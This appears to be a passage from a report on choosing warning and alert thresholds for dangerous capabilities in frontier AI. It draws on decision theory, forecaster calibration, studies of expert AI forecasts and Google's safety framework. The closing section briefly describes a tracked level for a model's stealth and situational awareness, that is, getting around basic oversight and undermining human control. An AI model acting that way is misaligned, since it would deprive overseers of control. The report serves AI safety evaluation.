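A developer may have no usable estimate of L or of the base rate. A method from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson needs neither. It sets a maximum acceptable rate for one kind of error, then makes the rate of the other as low as possible. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that the best way to do this is to set a cut-off on the likelihood ratio, as the cost-loss rule also does. The two methods rank the evidence in the same order but choose the cut-off differently.

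With the two humps 2 apart, a developer that accepts a miss rate of 5 percent will flag 36 percent of harmless models, and one that accepts only 1 percent will flag 63 percent. Choosing a miss rate also implies a judgment about costs. At a base rate of 5 percent, a 5 percent miss rate makes sense if a miss is about 69 times as bad as a false alarm, and a 1 percent miss rate if it is about 270 times as bad. A developer that picks 1 percent because it is a round number may not intend that ratio.

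Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, tried a closely related method on two programs that look for fire and smoke in camera images. Each program scores an image, and users commonly set the alarm to go off at a fixed score such as 0.5. At 0.5, one program missed 17.3 percent of the images with fire or smoke, about twice the other's 8.4 percent. Sandireddy instead used half of the 4,306 test images to set the cut-off so that only a chosen share of those with fire or smoke scored below it. He then measured the errors on the other half, and repeated this with 200 random splits.

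| Target for misses | Average miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8–4.9% | 1.2–3.0% |
| 1% | 0.9–1.0% | 6.7–21.9% |

The ranges cover both programs and three ways of scoring an image. Cutting the miss target from 5 to 1 percent multiplied false alarms by at least four, and in the worst case by more than eleven. Some images with a tiny distant fire or a faint plume scored zero, so the cut-off had to drop almost to zero to keep misses within the target. Similarly, if testers fail to bring out a dangerous model's ability, lowering the cut-off will not catch that model until the developer is flagging nearly everything.

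The 5 percent target also held only on average. With the standard scoring method, both programs missed more than 8 percent of the images that showed smoke without flames, but a smaller share of easier images. Since smoke is often the first sign of a fire, an early-warning system could meet its target and still do badly at detecting fires early.

Sandireddy used one collection of images and two programs, and the guarantee holds only if future images resemble the old ones. That last condition is a serious obstacle for AI developers, whose next model may differ from every earlier one. The method also needs confirmed examples of the danger. To promise a miss rate of 5 percent without raising the alarm every time, it needs at least 19 of them, and for 1 percent it needs 99. A developer with five confirmed dangerous models could promise nothing better than about 17 percent. (Methods that follow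 Neyman and Pearson more closely give a firmer guarantee but need still more data.)

### When nobody agrees on the probability

The cost-loss rule requires a probability of danger, and experts may disagree widely about it or decline to give one. A range is sometimes enough. If the threshold is 2 percent, experts whose estimates run from 3 to 30 percent all have reason to support a warning. But if the estimates run from 0.5 to 30 percent, the rule doesn't settle whether to warn. The ends of a range are also often as much guesswork as a single figure. A range still helps, because the experts only have to agree on whether the probability is above 2 percent, and they can look for evidence that would settle that.

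Another approach is to ignore probabilities and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In the invented case, the worst outcome of warning is a cost of 2 and the worst outcome of silence is a loss of 100, so the developer warns. But it would warn about every model, even a weak one with reassuring test results, so nobody would learn anything from the warnings. A milder version applies the worst case only within the range of credible estimates, so the developer warns if the highest of them is above C ÷ L. Reassuring test results can then prevent a warning by lowering the highest estimate. One alarmist can still raise it, so the developer has to decide whose estimates are credible, preferably before anyone has seen the results.

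The precautionary principle is a third approach. In the moderate form given by the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage could be serious or irreversible. The cost-loss rule is consistent with this, since it doesn't require certainty. A stronger form puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the hazard. An AI developer would then have to warn unless it could show that its model was safe, which is close to the position OpenAI took on Astra.

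The main objection to the strong form is that it would seem to forbid both releasing a model and delaying it, since either can carry unproven risks. A model that finds security flaws can help an attacker break into a hospital's network, but it can also help the hospital repair the flaws first, and they may stay open if the developer holds the model back. Defenders can reply that a mistaken delay is easier to undo than a mistaken release, because the developer can release a model a month late but can't recall one that thieves have already copied. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) likewise favours a larger margin of safety where harm is more consequential and harder to reverse. Dutch nuclear regulators go further than the cost-loss rule requires. For an accident with ten times as many deaths, they accept one hundredth of the probability rather than one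 tenth.

This reply is convincing when the delay is short and the harm is irreversible. It is weaker if the delay lasts years, or if a competitor is about to release a similar model anyway. Even with the burden of proof reversed, a developer that must "rule out" a capability needs a threshold for how much proof is enough, because no test can bring the probability of danger to zero. In the invented case, where warning was the default, that threshold was a likelihood ratio of 0.39.

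### Risk estimates and whose losses count

Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit on risk would in principle be the best basis for these decisions, because it concerns the harm itself. It lets a company compare cyber and biological dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths, so that it does not spend heavily on the smaller danger. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide, after seeing the results, that the risk was acceptable after all.

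Nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably, a difficulty the Frontier Model Forum also raises. This is partly because companies know more about what their models can do, while governments know more about potential attackers. A company that must stay under a limit also has a motive to make its estimates low. A developer that applied the cost-loss rule mechanically would face all of these problems when estimating L.

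Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds but not replace them. In the earlier power-grid example, analysts likewise used a limit on risk to choose the capability threshold, and testers then only had to compare the model with that threshold.

The company still relies on an unreliable estimate, but it has the advantage of making that estimate before it knows which product a strict threshold would delay. The approach is weaker when the two thresholds conflict. A company that finds its capability threshold allows too much risk may still leave it unchanged, either because the capability has substantial benefits or because the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. This gives it considerable room to ignore unwelcome estimates. As a check, Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a risk threshold could oblige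 the company to tell its board or a regulator, who might have a veto, or to run deeper tests that may have to include outside evaluators.

Experts seem to share this caution. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 specialists in autumn 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that risk thresholds should inform decisions to release a model averaged 1.22, while the statement that crossing one should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on release, averaged 0.00. The survey is not fully independent support, since Schuett also co-wrote the 2024 proposal. The researchers also acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

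A more basic objection to the whole approach is that C and L are sums of many people's gains and losses, and deciding whose to include is a political choice that no formula can make. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning would cost a developer 20 in lost sales and an attack would cost it 50 in lawsuits and lost customers. The cost-loss rule sets the developer's threshold at 20/50, or 40 percent. If the attack would cost everyone else another 1,950, the same rule sets the threshold for society as a whole at 20/2,000, or 1 percent.

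*A decision theoretic approach for issuing natural hazard warnings*, the draft of a 2016 paper by Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, shows the same effect with forecasts of heavy rain in Devon, England. The researchers assigned plausible losses to an insured householder and to the forecaster who issues the warnings, whose main loss is embarrassment. Both lose 100 if extreme rain comes without a warning. If a red warning, the highest level, precedes a nearly dry day, the householder loses 40 and the forecaster 70. The researchers calculated the best warnings for each from identical forecasts. The householder's rule gave a red warning when the forecast pointed to the heaviest rain, but the forecaster's rule never gave one. The forecaster's rule gave no warning before 25 percent of the most extreme rainfalls, compared with 3 percent for the householder's. The losses are the researchers' own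 guesses, but the example shows how poorly a warning system can serve its users when the people who run it worry about embarrassment.

Official limits on risk vary for similar reasons. Koessler and colleagues cite a review in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. They accept that setting such a limit requires hard moral judgements, including how much to value a human life or the interests of future generations, but argue that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model. They would prefer regulators to make them, because regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives when most of the harm would fall on outsiders. The specialists in the survey disagreed with leaving thresholds to companies alone (−1.43) and, less strongly,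 to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include both, along with academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

The cost-loss rule can't supply its own inputs, but this objection is not a good reason to abandon the rule. A developer that refuses to state its costs still has a threshold, and that threshold still favours some people over others. Economou and colleagues argue that an agency unable to quantify losses has no right to issue warnings. That is too strict for AI, where a rough warning may be much better than none, but a developer could at least publish the ratio of costs it assumes and let others dispute it.

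It could also publish its probability and let each recipient apply their own ratio. Richardson found that all users of five-day rain forecasts would gain more from probabilities than from a single yes-or-no forecast, if each chose the right threshold for themselves. A power company that can cheaply disconnect some of its systems from the internet might act on a 2 percent chance that a new model can break into them, while a small shop might wait for 20 percent. But recipients can't each decide whether the model is released, so someone has to choose one threshold for everybody.

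## Calibration of probabilities and expert judgement

A forecaster is calibrated when events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that rain falls on about 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast. If a power company plans to disconnect some of its systems whenever a developer puts the chance of danger above 2 percent, it needs about two in a hundred of the cases the developer rates at 2 percent to turn out to be dangerous. Discrimination is the separate skill of giving higher probabilities to cases that turn out to be dangerous than to harmless ones. The area under the ROC curve measures only discrimination, because it depends on how a forecaster ranks the cases and not on the probabilities themselves.

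Suppose two forecasters assess ten models, two of which later prove dangerous. Anna knows only that a fifth of such models are dangerous, so she gives each one a probability of 20 percent. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which models to hold back. Ben gives the two dangerous models 100 percent and the eight harmless ones 50 percent. He ranks the models perfectly, but his probabilities for the harmless ones are all too high. A developer that used his figures without adjusting them and warned above 2 percent would warn about all ten models.

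### The Brier score

The usual way to score probabilities comes from weather forecasting, where Glenn Brier introduced it in 1950. For each forecast, take the difference between the stated probability f and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and square it. The Brier score is the average:

Brier score = average of (f − o)².

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Kolassa explains in *The Brier score and its decomposition* that the score is "proper", meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. If the true probability is p and a forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p.

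Anna's errors are 0.04 on each harmless model and 0.64 on each dangerous one, for a score of 0.16. Ben's are 0.25 on each harmless model and zero on each dangerous one, for a score of 0.20. Ben does worse than Anna even though he can tell which models are dangerous and she can't.

In 1973 Murphy, who later wrote the history of Finley's tornado forecasts, showed how to separate the two skills. First group the forecasts by their stated probability. Then

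Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of forecasts in each group for which the event happened. Despite the name, lower values are better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall base rate, and higher values are better. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate. It measures how hard the events are to predict and is the same for everyone who forecasts them.

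Clara, a third invented forecaster, has some information about the ten models but less than Ben.

| Clara's forecast | Models | Dangerous | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% |

Half of her forecasts are 10 points too high and half are 20 points too high, so her reliability is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.025. The event rate in each group is 20 points from the base rate of 20 percent, so her resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. Uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Her Brier score is therefore 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.145, which matches the average of the ten squared errors.

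| Forecaster | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Ben | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Clara | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.145 |

Clara has the best score, but a developer with access to past cases should prefer Ben. Once the developer knows that his "50 percent" means harmless, it can replace the 50 with 0, which makes his score perfect. The same kind of correction improves Clara's score only to 0.12 and can't improve Anna's at all. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* defines reliability as the difference between the forecasts' scores before and after correction.

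Doctors who run clinical trials somewhat resemble Ben. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, their forecasts of whether a trial would achieve its main result had an ROC area of 77 percent, so they could distinguish trials that would succeed from trials that would fail moderately well. But they gave an average probability of 60 percent, and only 43 percent of the trials succeeded. Their Brier score was 0.25, no better than if they had said 50 percent every time. Their forecasts of whether trials would close on time were much worse. They gave an average probability of 72 percent, and 13 percent of the trials did. These doctors were forecasting the success of their own projects, and an AI developer is in a similar position when it estimates the danger of a model it hopes to sell.

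Ten forecasts are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to judge a forecaster. With five models in a group, the share that proves dangerous can only be 0, 20, 40 percent and so on, so the standard formula penalises Clara for saying 10 percent even if 10 percent was exactly right. *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* points out that the formula therefore makes forecasters look less well calibrated than they are. A base rate also means little when the questions range from elections to epidemics, as Merkle and Hartman (2018) observe in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*. A developer that pooled its biological and cyber forecasts could credit experts with good resolution when they knew only that one kind of danger was more common than the other.

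### When 2 percent means 10 percent

In the earlier hypothetical example, a warning costs 2 and an unwarned danger costs 100, so the cost-loss rule says to warn above 2 percent. Suppose experts give each of 100 models a probability just under 2 percent of being dangerous, and the developer stays silent about all of them. If the experts are calibrated, about two of the models are dangerous and silence costs about 200, as much as 100 warnings would. If ten are dangerous instead, silence costs 1,000, five times the cost of warning about every model, even though the developer followed the rule correctly.

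A Brier score barely penalizes underestimating a small probability, even when the error could stop a developer from warning. An estimate of 2 percent when the true probability is 10 percent adds only 0.0064 to the expected score. An estimate of 60 percent when the true probability is 90 percent adds 0.09, about fourteen times as much, but makes no difference to a developer that would warn in either case. A developer should therefore check its experts' calibration near its warning threshold rather than overall.

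With enough past cases, a developer can correct for miscalibrated estimates by adjusting its warning threshold. If 2 percent of the models that experts rated at 0.5 percent turned out to be dangerous, a developer that wants to warn at a 2 percent risk should start warning when experts say 0.5 percent. The experts don't have to change their estimates, and their ranking of the models stays the same.

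*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) tested such corrections on programs that return a score between 0 and 1 for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to let a message through to a chatbot. Some vendors present these scores as calibrated probabilities. The goal was to keep the share of harmful messages among those let through below a limit, which ranged from 5 to 50 percent. Two of the six datasets involved discarding documents instead. The paper compared three ways of choosing the cut-off score, each on 282 combinations of program, dataset and limit.

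| How the cut-off was chosen | Combinations with a measurable result | Share of those over the limit | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores taken at face value | 250 | 42% | 7.1 points |
| Best fit to past labelled cases | 209 | 52% | 1.2 points |
| Past labelled cases with a statistical margin | 153 | 8% | 0.1 points |

Taking the scores at face value led to the worst failures. In one case with a limit of 5 percent, the actual share was 78 percent. Fitting the cut-off to past cases made the excesses much smaller but not rarer, because a cut-off that only just meets the limit on old cases will often exceed it on new ones. Adding a margin prevented most of these excesses, but in 129 combinations the method found no cut-off it could certify. At the 5 percent limit, it certified a cut-off in only 10 of 47 combinations.

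The margin requires a lot of data. Even if every past case below the cut-off was harmless, certifying a limit of 2 percent with a 10 percent chance of error takes 114 such cases, since 0.98¹¹⁴ is just under 0.1. An AI developer would need 114 models that it would have stayed silent about, and someone would have to establish that each one lacked the dangerous capability. Capability flags mostly lack such labelled outcomes. The guarantee also holds only if new cases resemble the old ones, as with the fire detectors.

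A developer can instead check its experts' forecasts on questions whose answers will become known, such as what score the next model will get on a test, and assume that any bias it finds also affects their judgements of danger. That assumption may be wrong. The track records of intelligence analysts and AI forecasters give some idea of what such a check would find.

### Judging forecasters only by disasters

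Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that looking back after a disaster for whoever predicted it is a poor way to find good forecasters, because it rewards people who always predict disaster. Suppose a fourth forecaster, Dan, gives every one of the ten invented models a 100 percent probability of being dangerous. His Brier score over all ten is a very poor 0.80, but on the two dangerous models alone it is a perfect 0, equal to Ben's and much better than Clara's 0.16.

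Lerch and colleagues found the same thing in a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome combined a part that a skilled forecaster could know in advance with a part that nobody could. They compared a skilled forecaster, a forecaster who always predicted the long-run average, and an "extremist" who had the skilled forecaster's information but added 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast.

| Forecaster | Average squared error, all cases | Average squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
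|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The skilled forecaster looks bad on the largest outcomes because those are mostly cases where the unpredictable part happened to be large.

Forecasters may face severe punishment for such misjudgements. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for not warning of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people, and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. Forecasters who expect to be tried for missing a disaster but not questioned about a false alarm have a strong reason to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the incentive as forecasters see it: nobody checks the forecast if the disaster doesn't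 come, and they get the credit if it does.

Outside commentators are more tempted than AI developers to warn too often, because they lose little by predicting catastrophe from every new model, while a false warning can immediately cost a developer sales. Judging forecasters only by their hit rate, the share of dangerous capabilities they warned about, also rewards excessive warning, since someone who always warns scores 100 percent.

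The remedy is to group cases by the forecast probability rather than by the outcome. For example, an evaluator could take all the models that an expert gave a 20 percent chance of being dangerous and count how many proved dangerous. Where extreme events matter most, Lerch and colleagues suggest scores that give extra weight to the extreme part of the forecast, whether or not an extreme event occurred.

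### The record of intelligence analysts

Intelligence analysts are a useful comparison for AI developers' experts because they also assess unusual threats from incomplete evidence. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011 for reports on the Middle East and Africa. The analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability in internal drafts, and two experts from outside their division later coded the outcomes.

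The analysts did very well, with a Brier score of 0.074, whereas someone who knew only the base rate would have scored 0.240. Reliability was 0.016, resolution was 0.182, and the area under the ROC curve was 94 percent. Their main fault was that they were underconfident. They gave probabilities too close to 50 percent, and the typical gap between a stated probability and how often the events happened was 12.7 points. Mandel and Barnes found that moving the forecasts further from 50 percent, for example by replacing 75 percent with 90, 90 with 100 and 10 with 0, would have cut the gap to 4.6 points. They derived this correction from the same forecasts on which they tested it, and they advise other agencies to study their own records before adopting it.

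A developer with a low warning threshold shouldn't change 10 percent forecasts to 0, because that would suppress the warnings that a 2 percent threshold calls for. The analysts' scale also had no value between 0 and 10 percent, so their record can't show whether they could tell a 2 percent risk from an 8 percent one. The events they forecast weren't rare either, since an uncertainty of 0.240 means that about 40 or 60 percent of them happened.

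Many forecasts were too vague to score. About a fifth of those with numbers had ambiguous outcomes, and others used words like "could" instead of numbers. Scoring the ambiguous outcomes as partly true or unknown raised the Brier score only to 0.090, and treating the forecasts without numbers as 50 percent forecasts raised it only to 0.097, so leaving these cases out doesn't explain the good result. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), a larger follow-up, found that 1,609 of 3,622 forecasts were unusable because of imprecise language, though the rest were again well calibrated and underconfident. If a developer says only that a model "may" have a dangerous capability, nobody can score that forecast later.

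Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts did well partly because they had to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and officials. AI developers could copy that arrangement. Mandel and Barnes also contrast analysts, who only forecast, with doctors, whose treatment affects the outcome and who may never question a forecast if the patient recovers. A developer that adds safeguards after a warning is more like a doctor, because the safeguards can also affect the outcome.

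### How experts have forecast AI

The best evidence on AI experts' forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts. In 2022 it ran a tournament with 169 participants and 172 questions about threats to humanity. Its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that had answers by 2025. Participants had greatly underestimated AI performance on four benchmarks.

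| Test | Superforecasters' probability for what happened | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent and these probabilities were right, the chance of all four would be about 3 in 100,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts. But the results weren't independent, because the same progress in AI lifts scores on every test. If they were completely dependent, that chance would be as high as the lowest single probability, 2.3 percent for the superforecasters and 8.6 percent for the experts. That is still strong evidence against the superforecasters, but only moderate evidence against the experts.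 The resolved questions also covered other signs of AI progress, and picking out the surprises is a mild form of the selection that Lerch and colleagues warn about. The participants also expected far more progress on green hydrogen and carbon capture than occurred, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology.

Later surveys found more underestimates. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, according to tests by the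 institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio. If a government's threshold for acting were 1 percent, it would not have acted on the 0.3 percent estimate, even though AI had already met the condition under which the experts put the risk at 1.5 percent.

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader replied that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five where the 2026 forecast implied about two. A 95 percent interval around five out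 of fifteen runs from roughly 12 to 62 percent, which includes the 14 percent forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted it would reach 3.4 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Nearly all the progress that experts had expected over eight months took place in three weeks.

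Not every survey shows this pattern. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that another group's median forecasts were about right on tests of AI research and advanced mathematics. The group's one clear error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where its median forecast was 20 points too low. Cybench is only one test, but it measures one of the abilities that developers most need to judge correctly.

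Experts have also overestimated how much AI models would help novices. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median forecast was that 12 percent of novices with only internet search would complete the three core tasks, compared with 27 percent of those who also had AI models. The actual figures were 6.6 percent (about five people) and 5.2 percent (about four). Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40 percent for the group with AI, while superforecasters said 16 percent. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

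Experts have tended to predict that models would do well on tests later than they did, and in one trial they overestimated how much models help people in a laboratory. The first error delays warnings that rest on expert judgement. If experts' stated probabilities are too low by a factor of five, a developer that means to warn at 2 percent will not warn until the true probability is 10 percent. The second error leads to false alarms. The two errors may partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to do so exactly.

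The evidence, perhaps a dozen questions and a single laboratory trial, is too limited to support a numerical correction, and many of the questions concern related benchmarks. Nearly all the questions were about future models or results, whereas experts who advise on a capability flag usually have the model's test results. People who are slow to foresee progress may still judge a finished model well.

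A developer does not have to rely on forecasts to decide when to test. If its experts say a dangerous ability is five years away, it should still test for it in the next model, since the virology result came at least five years before most participants expected it. The developer can also combine many opinions. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, but no more accurate than a simple extrapolation of past trends. Giving more weight to the best short-term forecasters is harder to justify, because short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk.

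## Alert levels set below the dangerous level

AI abilities can arrive years before experts expect them, so a developer that waits for a test to show that a model is dangerous may find out too late. Developers test at intervals, and a new version can cross a capability threshold between two tests. Attackers may also get more out of a model than the testers did. Safeguards take time to build, so a developer that starts on them only after the model crosses the threshold must either delay the model or leave people unprotected. An alert threshold is a test result, set below the capability threshold, at which the developer starts to act. The gap between the two thresholds is the safety buffer.

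### How large the buffer should be

In a hypothetical example, a model is dangerous once a determined attacker can get it to score 80 out of 100 on a set of hacking tasks. The developer tests the model's latest version every three months and allows for everything that could make the current score understate the danger.

| Allowance | Points | How the developer might estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Progress until the next test | 12 | Scores have risen by up to 4 points a month |
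| Elicitation gap | 8 | Outsiders have scored up to 8 points more with earlier models |
| Measurement error | 5 | Repeated runs of the test differ by up to 5 points |

The alert threshold is therefore 80 − 12 − 8 − 5 = 55. A model that scores 54 today might have a true score of 59, which could rise to 67 when a skilled outsider uses the model and to 79 by the next test.

The elicitation gap is probably the hardest of these to estimate. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on industry practice, suggests that developers can sometimes estimate it from earlier assessments when a model is only a small improvement, but need more experiments after a large jump. Elicitation techniques also tend to improve quickly once a model is public, so the Forum advises developers to allow for better techniques, to treat a test result as valid for a limited time, or both. OpenAI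 regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

The 12 points for progress cover only the wait for the next test. If safeguards then take two more months to build, and the developer keeps releasing updates in the meantime, it should allow for five months of progress, or 20 points, and lower the alert to 47. A developer willing to hold back updates until the safeguards are ready can keep the alert at 55.

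Adding the allowances together may be too cautious, because it assumes that everything goes badly at once. Suppose that each allowance is a near-worst case, with a 1 in 20 chance of being too small, and that the developer really expects 6 points of progress, an elicitation gap of 4 and no measurement error. The expected total is then 10 points. If the three vary independently and follow bell curves, the near-worst case for the total is not 25 points but

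10 + √(6² + 4² + 5²) = 18.8.

An alert at 61 would then leave a 1 in 20 chance that a model just below it becomes dangerous before the next test. With the alert at 55, the chance is about 1 in 400.

The cost-loss rule can help choose between them. An alert usually costs less than a public warning, since it may lead only to further study and early work on safeguards. If an undetected danger costs 100, the best alert threshold depends on the cost of responding, as follows.

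| Cost of responding to an alert | Acceptable chance of an undetected crossing | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 61 |
| 2 | 2% | 59 |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 56 |

When alerts take little effort to handle, adding the allowances together comes close to the right answer. Adding them is also appropriate when they tend to be too small at the same time, which is plausible for progress and elicitation. For example, a new way of letting models work longer on a problem could raise both the next version's score and what outsiders get from the current one. A developer without data on how these errors move together has good reason to add the allowances. The stronger objection is that an alert set very low will go off for every new model, and staff will stop paying attention to it.

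Both methods assume that scores rise fairly steadily. If one round of training can take a model from 50 to 85, even an alert at 55 gives no advance warning. The Forum reports that many developers do a fuller assessment after a set amount of improvement or a set length of time, however far the model seems to be from danger.

### When good tests run out

A buffer also depends on tests that can detect abilities below the capability threshold. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how this can fail. The model uses a single scale of danger from 0 to 10 and assumes that testers can place every test on it. An AI system's true level is hidden, and testers estimate it as the highest level at which any test detects danger. In the model, a test never detects an ability that the system lacks, so the estimate can be too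 low but not too high.

Each level has a test sensitivity, r, which is higher where the tests are better. The probability that the tests find nothing between some level x and the true level y is

exp(−area under r between x and y),

where exp(z) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. If the sensitivity is the same everywhere, at k, this becomes exp(−k(y − x)), and the estimate settles at an average of 1/k below the truth.

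Bova and colleagues set a danger threshold at 5 and let the true level rise by one unit per time step. They compared good tests with tests a quarter as sensitive, then lowered the sensitivity of both to 0.1 above level 6, as if the testers had run out of money for harder tests. Their results correspond to starting sensitivities of 2 and 0.5.

| Tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay when detected, in time steps |
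|---|---|---|
| Good at every level | Almost zero | 0.5 |
| Weak at every level | Just under 10% | 1.5 |
| Good up to level 6, then almost none | About 10% | Just under 0.5 |
| Weak up to level 6, then almost none | 40% | 1.27 |

The last row has a shorter delay than the second only because many crossings that the testers would have detected late now go undetected. Judging a testing programme by its average delay would therefore make it look better when it missed crossings. When the researchers instead moved the danger threshold beyond the point where good tests ran out, the chance of missing the crossing rose above 80 percent.

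Bova and colleagues describe two failures. The first is bias: testers underestimate danger by a growing margin as models outgrow their tests. The second is that testers detect the crossing of a threshold late when they concentrate on levels below it and neglect those above. Concentrating on the higher levels also causes errors. With weak tests up to level 6 and good ones beyond, testers badly underestimated the danger as it approached the threshold, and detected the crossing about one step later than with consistent testing. The researchers therefore recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current estimate and tests of more severe dangers.

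Weaker tests need a larger buffer. By the same formula, if the alert is b units below the danger threshold, the chance that the tests have set it off by the time a model becomes dangerous is 1 − exp(−kb). For a 95 percent chance, b must be about 3/k, which is 1.5 units with the good tests and 6 with the weak ones. Six units is more than the whole distance from zero to the danger threshold, so no alert level would be low enough with the weak tests.

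Bova and colleagues expect competition to make both failures more likely, since companies racing to release models will cut testing time. They also describe motivated reasoning, in which staff on a tight deadline dismiss early warnings as false positives and spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal.

The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and that they could not work out sensitivities from published evaluations of real AI models. One particularly important assumption is that tests never give false positives. Under that assumption a lower alert level always looks better, so the researchers' model can show that a buffer is too small but not that it is too large.

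### Google's alert thresholds and tracked levels

Google describes its alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than its Critical Capability Levels. They are meant to catch a model that may reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and they can reflect expert judgement as well as test scores. Google fully assesses a new model before first releasing it outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version's capabilities have grown enough to undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. The time between assessments therefore varies, and Google may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds if rapid progress makes the buffer below the critical levels too small.

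When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, usually centred on safeguards. If Google judges that the risks are still acceptable and the model is far from the critical level, the plan may instead include changing the alert threshold.

This option is reasonable, because otherwise every later model might set off the same uninformative alert. In the invented example, suppose a model scores 58 and further work shows that outsiders can add only 3 points, not 8. The developer has good reason to raise the alert level from 55 to 60. But a developer could also raise the level a little for each new model until almost no buffer remained, even if every step looked sensible at the time. Google's framework gives no figure for the buffer. Developers could guard against this gradual erosion by publishing each change and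 naming the allowance that had proved too large.

Google kept its alert thresholds in version 3.1 of the framework, published on 17 April 2026, and added "Tracked Capability Levels", which are capability thresholds for harm that Google calls significant but not severe. Unlike a tracked level, an alert threshold can be reached by a model that has no ability that is dangerous in itself.

Google has set two tracked levels so far. One is for models that could help people with low to medium resources carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The other is for stealth and situational awareness, the ability of a model to get around basic oversight and to discover and use details of the setting it operates in. A model reaches this second level when Google can't rule out that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. At either level,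 Google assesses the remaining risk and applies safeguards in proportion. Only a critical level also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable.

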